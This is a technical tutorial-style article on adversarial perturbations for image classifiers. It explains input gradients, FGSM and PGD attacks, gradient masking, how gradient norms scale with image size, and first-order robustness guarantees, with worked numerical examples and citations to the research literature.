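# Why smaller input gradients can make a classifier robust to small perturbations, and when the robustness is only apparent

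## Adversarial perturbations, input gradients and two meanings of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model err. Image classification is the best-studied case. Shifting the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small to notice can make a network that had labelled it correctly give a wrong label, often with high confidence. The usual way to find such a change is to compute the input gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error measure grows as that value rises.

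Training a network to have small input gradients ought to protect it against adversarial perturbations, because a small change to the pixels should then not raise the error by much. Sometimes this works. In other cases, the gradient shrinks and the usual attacks fail, but a different search method can still find harmful perturbations.

### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list, $x$, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit.

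Suppose there are only three classes, and for a photograph of a cat the network returns the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for ship. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Training also needs a single number for how bad the answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. For the cat, the loss is $-\log 0.705$, or about 0.35. The loss approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

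The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so a negative margin always means a wrong answer. It is cruder than the loss and closer to what an attacker cares about. The cat has a margin of 1.0. If a perturbation moves the logits to 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0, the margin becomes −0.3, the answer becomes "dog" and the loss rises to 0.90.

### The attacker's budget

An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can fool any classifier, so robustness means something only relative to a limit. That limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, the largest size the perturbation $\delta$ may have in a stated norm. Two norms dominate the literature. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation of three values by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 has an l-infinity norm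 of 0.03 and an l2 norm of about 0.037. (Each norm has a partner, its dual norm, which is the right one for measuring the gradient.)

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set the budgets that most papers use: 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Computers usually store image values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. A value of 120, for example, can end anywhere between 112 and 128. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255, because this storage format discards them. The leaderboard's budgets are several times larger than that, but still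 small enough that the true label should stay the same.

The two norms allow different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the l-infinity limit allows, gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit of 0.5. An l2 attacker can instead change a single value by half its range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Neither norm covers every change that could cause an error. For example, a slight rotation can change an image's pixel values greatly, so Croce and colleagues treat robustness within these limits as necessary but not sufficient.

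Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has only partial knowledge, often just the network's outputs for images the attacker chooses.

### The input gradient and the attacks that follow it

Ordinary training uses the weight gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, which describes how the loss changes as the network's weights $\theta$ change and the image stays fixed. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, describes how the loss changes as the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. Papers on robustness often call the input gradient just "the gradient", as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) does after drawing the distinction.

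Both gradients come from backpropagation. A forward pass runs the image through the layers to compute the loss and stores the intermediate values. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. Training needs the derivatives only as far back as the first layer's weights. Continuing one step further, to the pixels, gives all 3,072 entries of the input gradient in a single backward pass.

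For the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formula that amounts to

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\left(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient its probability times the rate at which its logit gains on the correct class's logit. If raising one pixel value in the cat photograph increases the cat logit at a rate of 3, decreases the dog logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the ship logit unchanged, then the dog logit gains on the cat logit at a rate of −4 and the ship logit does so at a rate of −3. With probabilities of 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for ship, that entry of the gradient is 0.260 × (−4) + 0.035 × (−3), or about −1.14. Brightening the pixel therefore lowers the loss, and darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.011.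 That increase is small, but an attacker can change thousands of such values.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, pushes all of them at once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

FGSM changes each value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss, according to the sign of its gradient entry. The pixel in the example has a negative entry, so FGSM darkens it by 8/255. The size of a nonzero entry doesn't matter, so 1.14 and 0.00001 produce the same step. An entry of exactly zero produces no step, so a gradient of all zeros leaves the image unchanged. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

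One long step works well only if the gradient at the starting image remains a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the budget after any step that leaves it. For an l-infinity budget, it clips each value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the budget and took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. A value that started at 120 and always had a negative gradient would go to 118, 116, 114 and 112, then stay there. If the gradient changed sign, the value would reverse direction, which FGSM cannot do. Gomes tested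 an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 93% accuracy on clean images. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 28% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

The same procedures can serve as a defence. Adversarial training runs an attack on the current network at each training step, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

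$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attack approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner part, which reduced their digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later used PGD, which searches more thoroughly but needs more computation, because each of its seven steps requires a forward and backward pass before each weight update. This extra computation is one reason to want a faster method that works with the gradient directly.

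Adversarial training remains the standard approach. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses ImageNet networks adversarially trained with PGD at 4/255, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under attack at 4/255. Even the best defences still lose a good deal of accuracy to perturbations that barely alter the picture.

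### True and measured robustness

Figures like these need careful reading because "robust" has two meanings. A classifier is truly robust at an image if it classifies the image correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Its true robustness over a test set is the share of images for which this holds. Nobody can compute this share for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard for l-infinity and l2 budgets even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general.

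The robust accuracy that researchers report is the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack. An attack can miss harmful perturbations, so the reported figure may be higher than the true robust accuracy but not lower. A single CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work and got 44.04%. The true value is at most that, and might be somewhat lower. Other methods prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues warn that they often badly underestimate robustness, especially for networks whose training did not include the proof method.

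A gap of a dozen percentage points between the weakest and strongest attack is tolerable if the strongest attack's result is taken as the measure of robustness. Other networks in Croce and Hein's comparison had much larger gaps. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against a gradient attack that tried to raise the cross-entropy loss, so on that test alone it would have looked like one of the most robust classifiers in existence. Its accuracy was 0% against a version of the attack that targeted differences between logits instead.

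In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this discrepancy the model's obscurity to an attack. They define it as the average worst-case loss within the budget minus the average loss that the attack reaches. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, but an attack-based estimate is always biased in the model's favour. Optimising it is risky because a training method can improve the score by making the attack less effective. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, since one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness.

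Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial inputs that nonetheless exist, so measured robustness exceeds true robustness. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for defences that construct a model without "useful gradients". The paper's example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. This classifier has no gradient to follow, but perturbations that fool a smoothed version of it often fool the original.

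They also showed that an attacker can get around the problem by querying the defended model for labels, training a substitute network on them, and computing the perturbations from the substitute's gradients. In one test, they used a budget of 0.3 to attack a network that had gone through FGSM training at a budget of 0.15. Perturbations from the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, and perturbations from the substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. An attacker with full access to the weights should do better than one without, so the lower rate mostly reflects that the network's own gradients were a poor guide to perturbations that fool it. The gap nearly disappeared when the training budget was also 0.3, with rates of 0.91% and 1.31%.

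Masking can arise unintentionally. Gomes trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 16/255. It classified 71% of clean images correctly, 77% of images under an FGSM attack at 8/255, and none under PGD. A network that does better under attack than without it has not become robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already described the mechanism. Training against a single-step attack can succeed by making the loss bend sharply around each image, so that the attack produces weak perturbations.

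Masking does not require a small gradient either. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had an average gradient norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for its ordinary counterpart, but its gradients pointed in directions unhelpful to an attacker.

### What a small gradient could mean

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed training classifiers with a penalty on the input gradient. They reasoned that the gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to the pixels, so a network with smaller gradients should be harder to fool. Their penalised networks kept much more of their accuracy than undefended ones on FGSM images made to fool other models.

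But as they observe, the raw input gradient is also what many attacks use. For comparison, they tested defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier copy. On two of their three datasets, the distilled networks' input gradients vanished numerically, so FGSM returned the images unchanged and the networks looked robust. Perturbations computed on a different network fooled them easily.

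## How the gradient norm limits the rise in loss

We can express Ross and Doshi-Velez's reasoning about small gradients as a formula by approximating the loss around an image as linear and calculating the most that a perturbation of a given size can raise it.

### The first-order calculation

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L$ at an image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

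$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The estimated rise in loss is the sum, over all pixel values, of each gradient entry times the change in that value. Because the approximation treats the gradient as constant within the budget, the attacker only has to choose the $\delta$ that makes this sum largest.

With an l-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ independently between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The product $g_i\delta_i$ reaches its maximum, $\epsilon|g_i|$, when $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The largest rise in the linearised loss is therefore $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's l1 norm. This perturbation is the FGSM step, so FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly and can miss the worst perturbation only where the loss is not linear.

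An l2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, to $\epsilon$, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. The product $g\cdot\delta$ equals $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient. The attacker therefore chooses $\delta = \epsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$, and the loss rises by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. This perturbation changes sensitive pixels more than insensitive ones, whereas FGSM changes them all by the same amount.

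Both cases are instances of the dual norm, the largest change that a perturbation of size one can cause in a linear function:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} g\cdot u \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the result as a lemma. To first order, an attack of size $\epsilon$ in the l$p$ norm raises the loss by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. A gradient with just two entries, 3 and −4, shows how the norms differ at a budget of 0.01:

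| Norm that limits the attacker | Dual norm of the gradient | Best perturbation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1: 3 + 4 = 7 | (0.01, −0.01) | 0.07 |
| l2 | l2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | (0.006, −0.008) | 0.05 |
| l1 | l-infinity: 4 | (0, −0.01) | 0.04 |

An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker uses all of it on the most sensitive pixel. With two pixels, the three rises in loss are close together. But with 3,072 gradient entries of equal size, the l1 norm is about 55 times the l2 norm, so saying that a network "has a small gradient" means little without specifying the norm.

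The formula bounds how much an attacker can raise the loss, and the attacker can use it to find a perturbation that reaches the bound. Both results depend on the accuracy of the linear approximation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the approximation becomes exact for infinitesimal perturbations, but that higher-order terms may dominate for finite ones.

### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

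Take a two-class classifier whose margin is a linear function of the pixel values, $m(x) = w\cdot x + b$. The gradient of the margin is $w$ at every image, so the calculation is exact. Suppose the image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and the margin is 1.5.

The l1 norm of the weights is 3,072 × 0.02, or 61.4. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can lower the margin by 61.4 × 0.0314 = 1.93. The margin falls to −0.43, so the classifier misclassifies the image. Each pixel value contributes about 0.0006 to the change.

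Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.02 × 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 0.035. Overturning the margin would take a shift of 43 standard deviations. The adversarial shift is √3,072, or about 55, times as large as the typical random shift. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves more generally that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

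Training on noisy images is therefore a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with the budget randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the undefended network. They also attacked a linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

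Suppose a second linear classifier gives the same photograph the same margin of 1.5, but its weights have a third of the l1 norm, 20.5. The attack lowers its margin by 0.64, leaving 0.86. Dividing the first classifier's weights by three would not achieve this, because its margin would shrink too. At a margin of 1.5, any l1 norm below 1.5/0.0314, about 47.8, would protect this image. For a linear model, this proves that no attack of this size can succeed.

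Robustness also depends on the choice of norm. The first classifier's weights have an l2 norm of 1.11, so an attacker with the standard l2 budget of 0.5 can lower its margin by only 0.55. On the same image, the classifier is robust under this budget but not under the other usual one.

Even in this example, the first-order formula for the loss is inaccurate, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the margin. Up to sign, the gradient of the loss is the weight vector times the probability of the wrong class, which is 0.18 here. The formula therefore predicts a rise of 0.35 for the first classifier, but the loss rises by 0.73.

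### Why the norm grows with the size of the image

If a linear model has $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, an l-infinity attacker with a per-pixel budget of $\epsilon$ can shift its score by $\epsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many imperceptible changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the score. With $\epsilon$ and $m$ fixed, this suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs normally have smaller weights.

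Their corrected version starts from a single neuron connected to all $d$ pixel values. Standard practice is to draw the initial weights at random with variance $1/d$, which keeps the neuron's output at about the same scale however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. The l1 norm adds up $d$ of these:

$$\|w\|_1 \approx d\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}$$

To keep the l1 norm constant, the weights would have to shrink like $1/d$, much faster than they do. For a CIFAR-10 image $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, and for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it is about 443. The attacker's shift is eight times as large for the larger image because none of the terms in its sum cancel. Most of the terms in the neuron's ordinary output do cancel, so that output does not grow.

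An l2 attacker gains as much from larger images only if its budget grows with them. The l2 norm of these weights stays near 1 at every image size, so the gain comes from the budget, which has to grow like $\sqrt{d}$ to allow the same change per pixel. If the budget stays fixed, at 0.5 for example, this neuron's vulnerability does not grow.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for deep networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Their theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks under these assumptions:

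- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and each path through the network crosses a layer at most once.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent of each other.
- Any two weights that enter the same neuron are uncorrelated.

The result for the l1 norm also requires a symmetry condition. Every pixel must reach the output through the same collection of paths, where each path is described by the number of inputs to each neuron along it. Fully connected networks satisfy this condition exactly, and convolutional networks almost satisfy it, with exceptions at the image borders. Under these conditions, $\|\nabla_x L\|_q$ grows with the input dimension $d$ like $d^{1/q-1/2}$, so the l2 norm stays constant and the l1 norm grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

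In the proof, the derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all active paths from that pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Each neuron on a path multiplies the expected square of that product by 2 over its number of inputs, which is the variance of the weight, and by one half, for the chance that its ReLU is active. In a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, a path's expected square is therefore $1/d \times 1/h$. There are $h$ such paths, and the cross-terms between them average to zero, so the expected square of the derivative is $1/d$ and the width $h$ cancels. The widths of further layers cancel in the same way. A typical gradient entry therefore has size $1/\sqrt{d}$ whatever the depth and width, as it did for the single neuron.

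The theorem's assumptions describe networks before training and exclude some architectures, including residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, gives smaller gradients because its fixed weights are smaller than the random ones. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with average pooling on CIFAR-10, these were more robust than networks with other kinds of downsampling, but less robust than the theory predicts, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialisation. Starting every network from smaller weights would not solve the problem, because the signal would fade through the layers and make a deep network untrainable.

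A large gradient at the image would not help an attacker if it changed abruptly a short distance away. Later proofs rule this out for random networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that random networks of constant depth are so close to linear that a step whose length is about the output's size divided by the gradient's length flips the output's sign.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends this to random convolutional networks with smooth activations. With high probability, the output is at most a constant $a$ in size, the gradient's length at the image is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The gradient's length is therefore at least $2C/3$ throughout that distance, so an attacker who follows the gradient that far moves the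 output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to change its sign. The distance does not grow with the size of the image, so larger images need a smaller change per pixel.

### Gradient norm and vulnerability after training

Trained weights are neither random nor independent, so the theorems do not cover trained classifiers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested such classifiers on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks that all had six convolutional layers with 64 output channels each, followed by one fully connected layer. They trained the networks with penalties on the l1 or l2 norm of the input gradient, with single-step adversarial examples under l-infinity or l2 budgets, with seven-step PGD, and with a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the differences between the gradients of the logits. They varied the strength of each method.

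They then measured each network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability, meaning the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change. With PGD as the attack, the points from all the training methods fell close to a single curve, so the average gradient norm was nearly enough to predict a network's vulnerability. They repeated the measurement on the networks with the l1 gradient penalty, using FGSM, l2 attacks and DeepFool (an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary). Vulnerability differed a good deal from attack to attack but always rose almost linearly with the gradient norm.

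The average l1 and l2 norms were also nearly proportional across the networks, as they would be if the gradient entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. This would explain the finding that training against one norm protected about as well against the other. The hypothetical linear classifier that resists l2 attacks but fails under l-infinity ones is consistent with this, because shrinking one norm shrinks the other, but how small each has to be still depends on the perturbation budget.

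The experiment's main limitation is its small attack budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is more than six times as large. For a smooth function, this increase multiplies the first-order term by about 6 and the second-order term by about 39, so an approximation that works well at 1.3/255 may be poor at 8/255. The gap between FGSM and PGD on Gomes's undefended network suggests that a single gradient does not fully describe how the loss changes at the larger budget. The experiment therefore supports the linear approximation only for very small perturbations and for networks trained in these ways. A distilled network whose gradients have vanished numerically would fall far from the curve, because it would be very vulnerable despite having almost no gradient.

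### Image size after training

To isolate the effect of dimension, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained one network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and they spread out the convolution filters on larger images so the filters covered the same part of the picture.

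Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. With little or no PGD training, the average l1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts for untrained networks, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger PGD training weakened this dependence on dimension until it broke down. Accuracy hardly changed at first, but it began to fall at about the training strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared.

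A classifier can be exactly as robust on images enlarged by copying pixels as on the originals. It can average each block of copies and then apply the classifier for the small images. This preserves robustness because averaging never makes an l-infinity perturbation larger. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a matching result for the MNIST digits. When each edge is enlarged by a factor of $b$, the l2 perturbation at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable also grows by a factor of $b$, which is the same change per pixel. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training on enlarged digits still produced more fragile classifiers, but adversarial training removed this effect.

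In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) used a similar case to argue against the idea that high dimension causes adversarial examples. They wrote that the change an attacker can make to the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, so the ratio stays the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 and 200 by 200 pixels. Fooling 99% of the test digits took l2 perturbations of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

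Their objection holds for those classifiers, whose weights resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Such weights line up with the image, so the terms of the score add up much as the attacker's do. Random initial weights do not line up with anything. These results suggest that the growth with $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the network's initial weights and that training can correct it, at least when the extra pixels are copies.

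The results are more mixed for real high-resolution photographs, which contain extra detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels per edge and shrank them to the smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with image size, but PGD training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking images is not much of a defence.

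In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, at 64 to 400 pixels per edge. For each network, they measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, that figure fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and over 20 on the AI-generated ones as resolution rose. It would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the margins and the l2 norm of the gradient had stayed constant. For undefended networks on the same two collections, the factor ranged from under 7 to over 130. The square-root rule therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly, but its size only roughly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the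 cause is the geometry, the images or the networks.

After about 50 passes through the enlarged CIFAR-10 data, the average gradient norm kept falling on the training images and stopped depending on image size, even without PGD training. On the test images, it rose and still scaled with $\sqrt{d}$. A network can therefore look robust on its training images while its gradients on new images remain large.

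The other measurement compared the gradient at a test image with the average gradient between that image and its perturbed version. The perturbation was limited to 0.08% of the pixel range (0.2/255), which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Even over that distance, the gradient at the image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it, so the loss rose about twice as much as the first-order formula predicts.

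## What a guarantee needs besides a small gradient

A first-order estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two within 0.2/255 cannot guarantee robustness for a perturbation budget of 8/255. A guarantee has to account for both the approximation error and how far the loss can rise before the classifier gives a wrong answer.

### From a rise in loss to an error

Cross-entropy is awkward for this purpose because no single value separates right answers from wrong ones. With ten classes, the answer is right if the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. The answer is wrong if the loss is above log 10 (about 2.30), because the correct class then has less than a tenth and some other class must have more. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong.

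Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore use a loss whose sign gives the answer. It is the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class:

$$\ell(x) = \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x) - z_y(x)$$

With logits as the outputs, this loss is the negative of the margin, so the attacker has to raise it to $\ell_0 = 0$. The loss gap, $\ell_0 - \ell(x)$, is the increase the attacker needs, and here it equals the margin.

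The linear-approximation error is the most by which the true loss can exceed its first-order prediction within the budget:

$$\omega(\epsilon) = \sup_{x,\ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big(\ell(x+\delta) - \big[\ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta\big]\Big)$$

The supremum covers every image as well as every perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, $\omega$ is zero.

Within the budget, the first-order term adds at most $\epsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$ to the loss, and the approximation error adds at most $\omega(\epsilon)$. If the two together do not exceed the loss gap, no perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can succeed. Rearranging gives Finlay and Oberman's condition:

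$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*} \ \ge\ \epsilon$$

If an image has a loss gap of 1.5 and a gradient with an l1 norm of 20, the first-order term can add up to 20 × 0.0314 = 0.63 to the loss at a budget of 8/255. That leaves 0.87, so the condition guarantees robustness only if $\omega$ is at most 0.87.

Now suppose that $\omega$ is 0.5 and that training halves the gradient norm. Whether this helps depends on what happens to the other two quantities:

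| | Loss gap | Gradient norm | $\omega$(8/255) | Largest possible rise | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.13 | yes |
| Only the gradient shrinks | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.81 | yes, with more to spare |
| The gap shrinks too | 0.75 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.81 | no |
| $\omega$ grows | 1.5 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.61 | no |

In the last two rows, the network loses its guarantee even though its gradient is half as large as before. Finlay and Oberman cite defensive distillation as a real case of the gap shrinking along with the gradient. $\omega$ grows when the loss is flat at the image and steep a short distance away.

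The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because it adds the worst first-order rise to the worst approximation error, and these usually occur at different perturbations.

### Why omega is usually an estimate

Computing $\omega$ exactly would mean searching all perturbations within the budget, around every possible image, for the point where the loss most exceeds its prediction. Like the search for the worst perturbation, this search covers 3,072 dimensions and can miss the maximum. For a smooth network, a bound on the curvature would limit $\omega$, but that bound is also hard to obtain. Sampling is easy, but the largest sampled value may be lower than the true maximum, and a guarantee needs a value that is at least as large as the maximum.

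Finlay and Oberman recorded the largest approximation errors in batches of images and perturbations, fitted an extreme-value distribution to them, and took a value from its upper tail. They borrowed the method from earlier work on a robustness score now known as CLEVER. They call the resulting figures heuristic, and their own attacks pushed error rates above the estimated limits, which could not happen with proven limits. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a strong gradient penalty, the estimated limit on the error rate at 8/255 was 55.30%, but attacks reached 58.69%. For a network with a weaker penalty, the estimated limit at 2/255 was 19.40%, and the actual error rate was 24.92%.

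The estimates are still useful for comparing networks. With distances measured in l2, the undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average gradient norm of 3.05 and an $\omega(0.5)$ of 1.80. The network with a strong l2 gradient penalty had 0.35 and 0.02, so the approximation error fell proportionally more than the gradient. For an image with an average gradient to be safe at a budget of 0.5, the condition requires a loss gap of about 3.3 in the first network and about 0.2 in the second.

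### Bounding the gradient over a whole neighbourhood

One way to prove a guarantee without a linear approximation is to bound the gradient at every point the attacker can reach. If the gradient is small at all of these points, the margin cannot fall far, and there is no approximation error to estimate. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a guarantee of this kind for any classifier with continuously differentiable outputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*.

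Take the correct class $y$, a wrong class $j$, and the straight line from the image $x$ to the perturbed image $x+\delta$. The change in $z_y - z_j$ is the integral, along that line, of the gradient of $z_y - z_j$ multiplied by $\delta$. At each point, this product is at most the gradient's dual norm times the size of $\delta$. To change the answer from $y$ to $j$, the attacker has to cancel the whole difference between the two logits, so a successful perturbation must satisfy

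$$\|\delta\| \ \ge\ \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le R}\ \|\nabla z_y(x') - \nabla z_j(x')\|_*}$$

as long as it stays within the distance $R$ over which we took the maximum. The guaranteed distance is therefore the smaller of $R$ and the lowest value of this fraction over all the wrong classes. Any $R$ gives a valid guarantee, so we can choose the best one.

A larger radius allows a larger guarantee, but it can also increase the largest gradient norm, which reduces the guarantee. Suppose an image has a margin of 1.5 over its only rival, and the largest gradient norm is 25 within a distance of 0.02, 30 within 0.05 and 60 within 0.1. Dividing the margin by these norms gives 0.06, 0.05 and 0.025. The first guarantee is limited to 0.02 because its gradient bound holds only within that radius, so the best of the three is 0.05, which is enough for a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). For a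 linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula gives the exact distance to the nearest error.

The hard part is finding the maximum in the denominator. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for l2 distances and networks with one hidden layer. Within a distance $R$, the input to a hidden unit can change by at most $R$ times the length of the unit's weight vector, which puts upper and lower limits on the slope of its activation function. They combined the worst cases for all pairs of units into an upper bound on the gradient. In a deeper network, the same method would have to treat almost every path separately, and they left tight guarantees for deep networks as an open problem. The cross-Lipschitz penalty they introduced for training applies only at the training images, so it is a proxy for the maximum in the theorem.

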